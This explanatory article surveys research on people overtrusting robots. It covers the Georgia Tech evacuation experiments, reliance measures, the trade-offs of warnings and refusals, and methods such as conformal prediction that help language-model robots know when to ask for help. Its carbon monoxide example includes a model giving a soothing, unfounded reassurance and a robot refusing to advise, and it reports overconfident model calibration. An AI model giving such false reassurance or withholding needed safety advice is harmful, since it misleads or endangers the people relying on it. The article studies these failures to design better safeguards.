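# Robot uncertainty statements, refusals and handover to humans as safeguards against overtrust

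## Why people follow robots that give wrong directions

A robot in a building may have to advise people about safety, such as which way to leave, whether an alarm matters, or whether to call someone. Some of that advice will be wrong, and in experiments since the mid-2010s people have often followed robots they had just seen malfunction. Designers have four main safeguards against the harm this can cause. The robot can say how sure it is of its advice (an uncertainty statement), tell people in advance what it cannot do (a limitation statement), decline to advise (a refusal), or bring another person into the decision (escalation). How well each safeguard works depends on why people follow faulty robots.

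Researchers call the underlying problem overtrust, which means trusting a robot more than its reliability warrants. *Overtrusting robots*, by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, adopts a definition from Wagner, Borenstein and Howard in which a person underestimates how likely the robot is to err, how serious an error would be, or both. For example, someone might believe that a robot guide never gets lost, or know that it sometimes does but assume that a wrong turn in a fire would only cause a minute's delay.

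Aroyo and colleagues also separate overtrust, in which a person credits a machine with an ability it lacks, from complacency, in which a person stops watching a machine that needs watching. Trust in either case is an attitude, which experimenters cannot see, so they observe reliance, meaning whether the person acts on the robot's advice. People can rely on a robot they do not much trust because they are polite or in a hurry, and this is a possible explanation for most of the evidence below.

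### The Georgia Tech evacuation experiment

Paul Robinette and four colleagues ran the best-known test at the Georgia Institute of Technology and published it as *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the team recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, and did not tell them the study's real purpose. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that the volunteers were told they would follow a robot to a conference room and take a reading test, answering questions about an article, and that the researchers would also observe how well the robot could guide people.

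The wheeled robot had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, and a hidden researcher steered it. In the main experiment, it led 13 volunteers directly to the conference room. With another 13, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the right one. Each volunteer then shut the door, filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article. Meanwhile, the team filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm.

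When the volunteers opened the door, they saw smoke and the robot, which was lit with red lights and pointing its arms towards an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had come in through, marked with exit signs, was in the other direction. All 26 followed the robot, including the 13 who had watched it go wrong a few minutes earlier. Robinette told reporters that the team had thought it would need to do something to prove the robot trustworthy.

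The figure of "all 26" participants following the robot omits two people who never left the room. Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016) reported that 30 people began this part of the study and that the researchers excluded two others. Counting the two who stayed in the room, 26 of 28 followed the robot.

The team then tried to find out what would stop people from following the robot. Wagner's slides on the project, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, list three variants. Five volunteers met an immobilised robot and six met one that gave incorrect guidance, which leaves five of the 42 for the variant with a broken robot. In that variant, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter told the volunteer that it had broken down. People still followed it when the smoke came. Engadget reported that people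 followed even a robot that seemed to break down during the simulated fire.

The six people who got incorrect guidance saw the robot point into a dark room that was blocked by furniture and had no visible exit. Most of them, so at least four, still did not leave by the door they had come in through, though some of these may have hesitated beside the robot instead of entering the dark room. Georgia Tech Research Institute reports only that some followed the robot's directions.

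These six volunteers matter despite their small number because they were the only ones whose robot gave plainly dangerous advice. In the main experiment, the robot led people to a real exit at the back. Following it meant passing up a door they knew and trusting a robot that had performed poorly, which is a fair example of overtrust, but the route was not dangerous. Fire-safety planners might even approve of it. Wagner's slides note that people tend to leave by the door they entered, and crowding at such doors contributed to the 100 deaths in the 2003 Station nightclub fire. When the robot's advice was visibly bad, participants no longer all followed it. The researchers wrote that robot errors during the emergency were the only method they found that convinced participants not to follow.

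The researchers concluded that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning". But in the broken-robot variant, an experimenter told people plainly that the robot was malfunctioning and they still followed it, which suggests that a warning may not fix overtrust. That warning differed from the recommended one in ways that may matter. It came before the emergency rather than during it, and from an experimenter rather than the robot. It also concerned the robot's driving, so a volunteer could reasonably have supposed that someone had since repaired the machine. No group heard the robot itself say that its directions might be wrong while the smoke was in the hall, so the recommendation is a sensible guess that the experiment did not test.

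### What the volunteers were thinking

Some volunteers said they followed the robot because of the sign on its side. Most explained that the robot must know more than they did, or that nobody would have programmed it to lead people astray. Both of these explanations closely fit the definition of overtrust, because the volunteers assumed there was almost no chance of error based on the robot's purpose, and gave little weight to what it had just done. The researchers suggested that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure.

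Inattention may explain why people follow a robot's wrong directions as much as belief in the robot does. According to Wagner's slides, few volunteers noticed the exit sign, and most kept their eyes on the robot. Volunteers who missed the sign were not choosing between it and the robot. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes people in emergencies as tense, confused, inattentive and pliable, and says that they react to a robot without considering how well it performs. If that is right, a safeguard that requires people to stop and think depends on something they are unlikely to do in an emergency.

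Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021) suggest in *The Development of Overtrust* that danger itself may also make people more likely to follow a robot, partly because following it lets them share responsibility for a bad outcome. They contrast physical evacuations with virtual ones, such as the computer maze in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), where self-reported trust fell by 53% after poor guidance. The explanation is speculative, since a real corridor differs from one on a screen in many ways besides danger.

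Their own experiment examined how overtrust can build gradually, in a situation closer to life at home. They asked 110 people to imagine four weeks on safari while a robot fed their cat. Each day, participants chose between an enjoyable outing, during which they couldn't check on the cat, and a dull drive to a village where they could check and call for help if the robot had failed to feed it. The robot worked almost flawlessly until the fourth week, when it failed on three consecutive days. The cat died if the participant had gone on the outing on all three. Trust rose quickly with each good day, and participants checked less often. Demonstrations of the robot's skill and other people's reports about it had little lasting effect. The cat was imaginary and the robot appeared only on video, but it is a familiar pattern for weeks without an accident to feel like proof that none will happen.

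People may comply with a robot even when they doubt it. Aroyo and colleagues describe an experiment by Salem and colleagues in which a robot behaved erratically and then made odd requests, some of which damaged property or gave away private information. Participants rated the erratic robot as less reliable and less trustworthy but still complied with most of the requests. Wagner's slides recount a study by Booth and colleagues in which a robot asked students to let it through a secure door. Of the 15 students who said afterwards that they had thought it might be carrying a bomb, 13 let it in. Since people in both studies complied despite noticing that something was wrong, a safeguard that only makes people notice a problem could also fail.

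### How much weight the experiment can bear

The researchers suggested several explanations other than overtrust. The volunteers may have guessed that they were in no danger. The slides report low scores for realism, but also a noticeable change in how confused people felt. Students may be more at ease with technology than other people. Some volunteers may have followed the robot out of politeness, or because they thought they had to follow it to finish the study. This last possibility is a serious concern because the experimenters had given them the task of following the robot ten minutes earlier.

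Every volunteer met a robot in the hallway, so we don't know how many would have followed a flashing arrow or a man in a high-visibility vest to the back exit. The experiment therefore shows that people will follow a robot with a bad record, but not that they trust robots more than other guides.

Later work involving Wagner also found that most people followed the robot. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (2023), Nayyar, Paik, Wagner and colleagues set off a smoke alarm on unsuspecting participants while a robot offered to lead them to a distant and less familiar exit. About 95% of the 112 participants, tested across several conditions, followed it. But when Wagner reviewed the field in 2021, he found only one evacuation experiment from outside his own group that used a physical robot and human subjects, and in that experiment the robot influenced roughly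 12% of the evacuees to follow it. The wide gap suggests that much depends on the set-up, such as whether the person is alone, whether a crowd is moving the other way, and whether anyone has introduced the robot as a guide. Wagner's group acknowledged in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) that its work had left many factors unexplored and that live evacuation experiments are daunting to run.

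One response is to stop robots from giving directions. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) cites overtrust, along with legal liability and ethical concerns, as a reason for robots to stay out of the way in an evacuation and guide nobody. Evacuees then lose the help a robot guide could have given, and missing or bad advice can still kill people when no robot is involved. Wagner notes that people were still at their desks six hours into the evacuation after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, and that in 2001 loudspeaker announcements told people there to return to their desks.

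### Robots in the home

Unlike the Georgia Tech robot, which pointed, a conversational home robot talks, usually by means of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, so a resident can ask it questions. Such robots are still rare. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) describes humanoids that might tidy a house as prototypes. Manufacturers shipped about 2,500 humanoids of all kinds in 2024 and will ship around 82,000 in 2026, according to one market forecast, compared with some 5 million industrial robots already at work. Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, expects robots in daily life within five to ten years. For now, researchers have hardly any homes where they can observe people taking safety advice from a robot, and most of what they know about the four safeguards comes from studies that used text on screens.

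### A carbon monoxide alarm at night

Suppose a carbon monoxide alarm sounds at three in the morning. The gas has no colour or smell and can kill people in their sleep. The robot in the hallway has a camera and a microphone but no sensor for the gas. The half-awake resident asks it whether it is safe to go back to bed.

A language model can easily produce a soothing answer, for instance that the alarm probably needs a new battery. The guess might even be right. A resident who takes it for a reading of the air is overtrusting the robot, and may not wake up. Each safeguard would put something else in place of that answer:

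| Safeguard | What the robot would say |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty statement | "I'm not sure why the alarm is sounding. It could be gas, or a fault in the alarm." |
| Limitation statement | On the day it is set up: "I have no carbon monoxide sensor, so I can never tell you whether the air is safe." |
| Refusal | "I can't advise you on whether to go back to bed." |
| Escalation, by referral | "Go outside now and call emergency services from there." |
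| Escalation, by robot-initiated contact | "Go outside now. I'm calling emergency services." |

If the robot only states its uncertainty, states a limitation or refuses, the resident is left standing in the hallway with the alarm still going. Such a response is honest about what the robot cannot tell but leaves out the useful advice it can give. The robot cannot find out what set off the alarm, but it can still tell the resident to go outside and call for help, because that is the right action for every cause the resident cannot rule out from the hallway.

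Let *p* be the chance that there is gas in the house, *L* the loss if the resident sleeps in it, and *c* the inconvenience of going outside for nothing. Going outside is the better choice whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *c*/*L*. If dying in bed is at least ten thousand times as bad as spending half an hour in the cold, any chance of gas above one in ten thousand is enough, and a sounding alarm puts the chance far above that. The robot can therefore give this advice with confidence even if it cannot determine whether *p* is 5% or 80%.

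So it matters which part of the message the robot expresses doubt about. "I'm not sure, but you should probably go outside" weakens the one instruction the resident needs. If the robot instead says "I don't know what set it off. Go outside now and call emergency services", it admits its uncertainty about the cause without weakening the instruction.

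## What appropriate reliance means and how a safeguard is judged

A resident who doubts the robot may still act on what it says and go back to bed, because it is three in the morning and the bed is warm. If there is gas, going back to bed endangers them whether or not they trust the robot.

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), explain how trust and reliance can differ. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. People's beliefs about a machine shape their trust in it, trust shapes what they intend to do, and circumstances then determine whether they do it. For example, an operator may trust an automatic system but not use it because there is no time to switch it on.

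Answers to questions about trust predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's answers on a scale of trust and intention to rely on an AI system explained about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with its advice. A drop in questionnaire trust after a warning is therefore weak evidence that the warning changes what people do.

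Appropriate reliance means avoiding two errors. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called these misuse, which is relying on automation too much, and disuse, which is neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a malfunctioning navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. For advice, the equivalents are overreliance, which is following wrong advice, and underreliance, which is rejecting right advice.

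It is not always obvious whether safety advice was right. Suppose the robot tells the resident to go outside and the alarm turns out to have a flat battery. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and always picks the option with the best expected result. By that standard, going outside was right even though it proved unnecessary, because nobody in the hallway could have ruled out gas.

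### Asking people twice

Someone who ends up agreeing with a robot may have changed their mind or may have thought the same all along. To find out which, experimenters ask people to answer a question, show them the advice and then let them answer again. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, took this method from research on advice between people and built two measures on it. They count only the cases where the advice contradicts the first answer, which leaves four outcomes when each question has two possible answers:

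| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |

The two measures are ratios between 0 and 1:

- Relative AI reliance is the uptake of right advice. Of all the cases where the person was wrong and the advice was right, it is the share where the person switched to the right answer.
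- Relative self-reliance is the resistance to wrong advice. Of all the cases where the person was right and the advice was wrong, it is the share where the person kept the right answer.

Each ratio is misleading without the other, as Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment shows. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a computer program that was wrong half the time by design. When people saw the advice without an explanation, they kept their answer in 72% of the cases where they had been right and the program was wrong. They switched to right advice 30% of the time and to wrong advice 28% of the time, so they were mostly keeping their first answer whatever the program told them. The researchers, however, took the 72% as a sign that people could tell when the advice was wrong. When the program also highlighted the words behind its verdict,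 people switched to right advice more often, 39% of the time, and resisted wrong advice about as often as before, 69% of the time.

The method has become standard, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found that 20 of the 22 experiments it reviewed asked people to answer before and after the advice. The method suits a home robot poorly for two reasons. First, experiments make people commit to their own answer, which probably makes them more careful, while a half-awake resident asks the robot first and may never form one. Second, the two ratios leave out every case where the person and the adviser agree from the start. If the resident hopes that the alarm is faulty and the robot wrongly says it probably is, neither ratio counts the mistake, though this may be the most dangerous case because nobody objects.

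### When a warning pays for itself

Suppose a robot gives advice 100 times and is right 80 times. If people follow 90% of the right advice and 90% of the wrong advice, they follow wrong advice 18 times and reject right advice 8 times.

The designers add a warning, such as "I may be mistaken", to everything the robot tells people. People now follow 70% of the advice, again whether or not it is right. If the designers instead use a targeted signal that appears mostly when the advice is wrong, people follow 50% of the wrong advice and 85% of the right advice.

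| | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Right advice rejected (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 18 | 8 |
| Blanket warning | 14 | 24 |
| Targeted signal | 10 | 12 |

The blanket warning prevents 4 cases of overreliance and adds 16 of underreliance, so it reduces harm only if following wrong advice is more than 16/4 = 4 times as harmful as rejecting right advice. The targeted signal prevents 8 cases of overreliance and adds 4 of underreliance, so it reduces harm if following wrong advice is more than 4/8 = 0.5 times as harmful as rejecting right advice.

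More generally, let *r* be the share of advice that is right. Let *d*<sub>wrong</sub> and *d*<sub>right</sub> be the amounts by which the safeguard lowers the following of wrong and right advice. The break-even ratio is

(*r* × *d*<sub>right</sub>) / ((1 − *r*) × *d*<sub>wrong</sub>).

A blanket warning lowers both kinds of following equally, so the *d* terms cancel and leave *r*/(1 − *r*). This ratio depends only on the robot's reliability, not on the warning's wording or strength. The more reliable the robot, the harder it is for a blanket warning to be worthwhile. The ratio is 19 for a robot that is right 95% of the time and 99 for one that is right 99% of the time.

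If wrong advice is harmful enough for a blanket warning to have a net benefit, a stronger warning would have a larger one, and the best warning would stop people from following the robot altogether. Such a robot should probably withhold that advice, using a threshold to determine when to decline.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, proved a version of this for yes-or-no decisions in which both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If people cannot tell right advice from wrong, and the adviser does better than chance, then following the advice less often always makes their decisions less accurate. In the example, the blanket warning lowers the number of right decisions from 74 to 62. The targeted signal raises it to 78, but people who always obeyed the robot would get 80. The signal is better than always obeying only if following wrong advice is more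 than 1.2 times as bad as rejecting right advice.

In the carbon monoxide case, one mistake is much worse than the other, and which one depends on what the robot advises. If it tells the resident that it is safe to go back to bed, following wrong advice can be fatal, while rejecting right advice means half an hour in the cold. A warning on that advice passes almost any break-even test. If it tells the resident to go outside, rejecting right advice is the worse mistake, and a warning that makes even a few people stay indoors does more harm than good. A robot that attaches the same warning to everything will make people less likely to follow the advice they most need to follow.

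Guo and colleagues provide some evidence that telling right advice from wrong matters more than the overall amount of reliance. They reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. People followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this only slightly reduced their performance. Most of the reduction came from following the AI on questions where they should not have.

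### Three safeguards tested on 400 people

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) is one of the more careful tests of whether safeguards improve reliance on a language model. Each of 400 online workers answered two hard logic problems from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and two questions about how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a photographed jar. They gave an answer, read advice written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and answered again for a small bonus. The researchers had prepared both good and bad advice and showed each about equally often.

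One group saw the plain advice. For the others, the researchers changed it in one of three ways:

- A disclaimer at the end of every answer reminded people to verify the information.
- Red and pink highlighting marked the words to which the model had given a low probability.
- An implicit answer gave the reasoning but left people to work out the conclusion.

Each of the three reduced overreliance in at least one of the tests. In general, though, they did not improve appropriate reliance, because people also tended to follow less of the good advice. The results for the LSAT questions were:

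| | Followed right advice | Resisted wrong advice | Appropriate reliance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

The last column divides the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice, so a value of 1 means that people followed right and wrong advice equally often. The disclaimer was the only change that raised this ratio significantly (p = .04). Highlighting and the implicit answer clearly improved resistance to wrong advice. People also followed right advice less often with these two changes, but that could have been due to chance.

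On the jar questions, nothing raised the ratio significantly. The implicit answer had the largest effect. When the researchers counted any movement towards the advice as reliance, the implicit answer raised resistance to bad advice from 15% to 43% but cut the uptake of good advice from 91% to 67%. People had to do a sum to find out what the model recommended, and many apparently didn't do it.

The disclaimer succeeded even though everyone in that group saw the same sentence whether the advice was right or wrong, and its effect differed between the two cases. Perhaps it prompted people to reread the problem, which contained everything they needed to check the answer. They could not check a bean count in the same way, and the resident in the hallway cannot check the air. The result is also not strong evidence, because its p-value was .04 and it was one of twelve comparisons of this ratio.

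Fewer cases of overreliance did not produce more right answers either. This is partly because Bo and colleagues, unlike Schemmer and colleagues, count it as resistance when someone rejects a wrong answer from the model but keeps a different wrong answer of their own. People's first answers to the LSAT questions were right 36% of the time and their final answers 46% of the time, with no significant difference between the groups. If everyone had chosen the right answer whenever either they or the model had it, 62% of final answers would have been right.

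People also did not seem to know when they had chosen badly. On the LSAT questions, their confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after a right one.

The experiment probably makes the safeguards look better than they would in use, because half of the advice was wrong. On the LSAT questions, highlighting reduced how often people followed right advice by 14 percentage points and wrong advice by 18. With equal amounts of right and wrong advice, the break-even ratio is about 0.8. If people reacted the same way to an adviser that was right 80% of the time when they disagreed with it, the ratio would be about 3.1.

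Other experiments have found similar trade-offs. In *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, 126 people classified images with AI advice. Explanations shown with confidence scores made them better at resisting incorrect advice but worse at accepting correct advice. Raees and Papangelis found mixed results across the 22 experiments they reviewed, and included displaying the AI's uncertainty among the measures that had no effect. Nearly all of these experiments used lay people or online workers, and none of the tasks described here put anyone in danger.

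### Five conditions for reducing harm

The argument that a safeguard reduces harm rests on five premises:

1. The robot detects that its advice may be wrong.
2. The person understands the signal.
3. The person rejects bad advice more than good advice.
4. A better course of action is available in time.
5. The harm avoided exceeds the help lost.

When the robot gives wrong advice, a signal can prevent harm only if it gets through the first four steps. If each step succeeds 80% of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded, the signal prevents harm in only 41% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

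A robot can miss errors that it has no sign of, but it can also flag too much correct advice. Suppose its advice is right 95 times in 100, and it flags 80% of the wrong advice and 20% of the right advice. Out of 100 pieces of advice, it will flag 4 that are wrong and 19 that are right, so more than four in five of its warnings will be false. Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms commonly lead people to stop using a system, and that these alarms often occur because designers ignored how rare the real problem was.

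People may notice a signal but misread it. Bo and colleagues suspect this happened with the highlighting, which marked unlikely words rather than doubtful claims. People who saw it rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful but did not get better at telling good advice from bad. The volunteers at Georgia Tech whose robot had broken down may have understood the announcement but assumed it no longer applied.

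Even a signal that people understand may change how much they rely on the robot without changing which advice they follow. A rise in overall appropriate reliance can hide this, because people make more right decisions when they follow a mostly correct adviser more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (38%) as without them (40%). The researchers warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. In an emergency, people may not act on the signal at all, as when students let a robot through a secure door while thinking it might be carrying a bomb.

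Rejecting bad advice helps only if the person then does something better. Most people in Bo and colleagues' experiment started with a wrong answer to the LSAT questions, so rejecting bad advice and keeping their own answer gained them nothing. In a smoky corridor, the better option may be a door a few metres away that nobody has noticed. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) lists failing to recognise that an alternative exists as one cause of both misuse and disuse. If only half of those who reject wrong advice find a better option, the blanket warning in the example prevents 2 harms instead of 4, so its break-even ratio rises from 4 to 8, and the ratio for the targeted signal rises from 0.5 to 1.

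A safeguard can meet the first four conditions and still do more harm than good if it leads enough people to reject good advice or takes too long. In the jar task, people given the implicit answer spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they spent on their first answer, as people given the plain advice. That delay hardly matters in a task about jellybeans, but it could matter when there is smoke in the hall. The weighing of harm and good should also include later occasions, since a resident who has sat through a dozen needless warnings may ignore a necessary one.

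The four safeguards depend on these conditions to different degrees. A limitation statement does not require the robot to detect anything at the time, because the robot's maker already knows that it has no gas sensor, but the resident has to remember the statement months later. A refusal leaves no bad advice to reject, so its success depends almost entirely on whether the resident knows what else to do. If the robot calls for help itself, the call can work even when the resident has understood nothing, if someone answers and can act in time. An uncertainty statement needs all five conditions, starting with a robot that can tell when it might be wrong.

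## Whether a robot can tell when its advice may be wrong

A robot can say "I'm not sure" at the right moments only if it can estimate how likely it is to be wrong. Engineers judge such estimates by their calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* that answers given with 45% confidence should be right about 45 times in 100.

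Suppose a robot answers 200 questions and attaches a confidence to each answer:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right answers | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0 points |
| 80% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 100 | 75 | 75% | 20 points |

The robot's confidence is accurate when it states 60% and too high when it states more. The usual summary figure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers at each confidence level. Here it is (50 × 0 + 50 × 10 + 100 × 20) / 200 = 12.5 percentage points.

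A robot's stated confidence can have a low calibration error and still not be useful. The robot in the table was right 140 times out of 200, so if it had stated 70% confidence every time, its calibration error would have been zero. But listeners would have learned nothing about which answers to doubt, just as with a blanket warning. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 50% and perfect separation scores 100%. This robot scores 57%, so a warning based on its confidence would be almost as likely to appear with right advice as with wrong advice.

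### Three ways to estimate a model's uncertainty

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then picking one. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen words gives the probability of the whole answer with little extra computation. However, longer answers tend to get lower probabilities. Ten words at 90% each come to 35%, and twenty come to 12%, even if both answers are equally true. Wording also matters, since "the battery is flat" and "it needs a new battery" split the probability between them although they mean the same thing. Many companies do not let customers see their models' probabilities. Ulmer and colleagues cite evidence that these probabilities become less well calibrated when companies train a model on people's ratings of its answers.

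Asking for confidence as a number works with any model, but the model generates that number as it does other text, from patterns it learned in training. Ulmer and colleagues counted percentages in several text collections and found that 100 was especially common in news articles, where people often claim to be certain, while 50 was more common in books and Reddit comments. They then asked six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect facing an interrogator. The calibration of the answers varied drastically between roles, and calibration errors in their tests reached 44%. A manufacturer that instructs a home robot to be reassuring may therefore change the robot's stated confidence as well as its tone.

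The remaining method is to ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness, and see how often the answers agree in meaning. If nine out of ten answers give the battery as the cause, the model's confidence in that explanation is 90%. This takes many times as much computing, and it misses any error that the model makes consistently. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) reports cases in which a model never chose the right option in 20 attempts, so the method gave that option a probability of zero.

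Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, compared all three methods on factual questions. For gpt-oss-120b, a model from OpenAI, the results on a difficult set called SimpleQA were:

| Method | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | 69 points | 71% |
| Asking for a number | 56 points | 73% |
| Repeated answers | 34 points | 78% |

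Repeated answers did best, but even their calibration error was large. It fell to 21 points on an easier set of questions. The discrimination scores are more encouraging because they show that all three methods give some information about which answers are wrong. A robot could use any of them to decide when to warn people, as long as nobody took the percentages literally.

### Deciding when to ask for help

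Ren and colleagues, at Princeton University and Google DeepMind, built a procedure that uses a model's probabilities without assuming they are accurate. Their robot receives an instruction such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when a metal bowl and a plastic bowl are on the counter. A language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the program adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then chooses a letter, and the probability it gives each letter serves as its confidence in that option. Because every choice is a single letter, the length of the answer no longer affects its probability.

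The next part is a statistical method called conformal prediction. It requires a set of past cases in which a person has recorded the correct option. With 99 past cases and an error allowance of 10%, it works like this:

1. For each past case, subtract the probability that the model gave the correct option from 1. If the model gave it 0.70, the score is 0.30. A high score means that the model thought the correct option unlikely.
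2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.82.
3. In a new case, keep every option whose score is 0.82 or less, which means every option with a probability of at least 0.18.
4. If exactly one option remains, carry it out. Otherwise, ask a person.

Suppose the model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.60 and the metal bowl 0.25. Both pass, so the robot asks which one the person meant. If the plastic bowl gets 0.90, only it passes, and the robot puts it in the microwave without asking.

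With *N* past cases and an error allowance of *ε*, the threshold is the score with rank (*N* + 1) × (1 − *ε*), rounded up to a whole number. Here the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 past cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked together. In 90 of those places it is no higher than the threshold, so the correct option stays on the list at least 90% of the time. If the person always picks the correct option when it is on the list, the robot will choose correctly at least 90% of the time.

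This guarantee holds even for a poor model, because the robot compensates by asking for help more often. Ren and colleagues tried the procedure with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the letters D and E regardless of which options they labelled. The robot still met the 85% target, but it needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% when it used Google's PaLM 2.

The team also tested the procedure on a real robot in an office kitchen, using PaLM 2. The robot chose an acceptable plan in 87% of trials, compared with 62% when it never asked for help. It completed the task in 76% of trials, below the 85% target, because the guarantee covers the choice of plan and assumes that the robot can carry it out.

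### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee depends on new cases resembling the old ones. For example, if a robot's makers collected their cases in a test kitchen during the day, the guarantee does not cover a smoky hallway at night. Rahaman (2026) writes in *When Environments Shift* that such guarantees "collapse" when the environment changes, and proposes generating artificial cases to match the new conditions.

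Even when conditions stay the same, the 90% is an average over all cases. If one question in a hundred concerns a gas alarm, a robot could get every one of those wrong and still meet its target. The 90% is also an average over the sets of past cases that the makers might have collected. With a particular set of 99 cases, the true rate would usually fall between about 83% and 95%. To reduce this variation, Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and adjusted the threshold so that the target would hold for 99% of such sets.

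A weakness that matters more for overtrust is that the guarantee limits errors across all cases, including those where the robot asks, so the error rate can be much higher in the cases where it doesn't ask. In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024) tested Ren and colleagues' procedure with GPT-4 Turbo on written household tasks, some of them hazardous. The model was certain enough not to ask in 22.5% of cases, and it was wrong in 35.3% of those. These errors made up only about 8% of all cases, well within the allowed 15%, but a person who took the robot's silence as a sign of competence would have been misled more than a third of the time.

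Liang and colleagues' remedy was to give the model a library of worked examples that explain why an option is safe or what makes an instruction ambiguous. The model looks up the most similar examples and reasons about the options before choosing. They tested this both with a conformal threshold and without one:

| | Asked needlessly on clear tasks | Wrong when certain | Correct option on the list |
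|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues' procedure | 51.3% | 35.3% | 84.5% |
| Worked examples, with threshold | 6.4% | 21.6% | 87.5% |
| Worked examples, no threshold | 0% | 3.8% | 96.5% |

The version without a threshold performed best on every measure here but has no guarantee. A designer who chooses it assumes the test tasks are typical. The guarantee depends on much the same assumption, so giving it up may matter less than it seems.

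### Later tests and extensions

Harder tasks have shown how heavily conformal methods depend on the model's probabilities being informative. Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025), in *AmbiK*, wrote 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions, one clear and one ambiguous. For example, when there is a ceramic mug and a glass one, the clear version asks for coffee in the ceramic mug and the ambiguous version asks for coffee in a mug. About 15% of the pairs involve safety, such as which plate can go in the microwave. They tested three conformal methods, including Ren and colleagues', with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two smaller Llama models. In most set-ups, the simulated robot either always asked for help or never did, whether or not the instruction was ambiguous.

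Telling the model to label its own choice "certain" or "uncertain" usually gave more accurate options than the conformal methods did. When the team reran Ren and colleagues' procedure on its original, simpler tasks, it performed about as well as first reported, so it probably succeeded partly because those tasks were simpler. All four models are old, and newer ones may be better at telling clear instructions from ambiguous ones.

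*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a system meant to work without assuming that a robot can carry out whatever it chooses. A robot arm predicts the outcomes of several possible movements, describes each outcome in words, and adds the option "none of the above". If several options pass the threshold, the robot asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" passes, it asks a person to correct its movements. An advice-giving robot would need a similar distinction, because a person would need to respond differently to "I don't know which room you mean" than to "I have no way of finding out".

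Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, set the threshold for asking for help based on whether whole tasks fail. This matters because a robot with a 1% chance of ruining the task at each of 20 steps fails 18% of the time. They ran practice tasks with many candidate thresholds and kept those with so few failures that a true failure rate above the limit was very unlikely, then chose the one that required the least help. In simulation, the system succeeded 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points more often than a similar robot that never asked for help. *CPNav* (2026) applies conformal prediction to robots that search for objects in unfamiliar surroundings.

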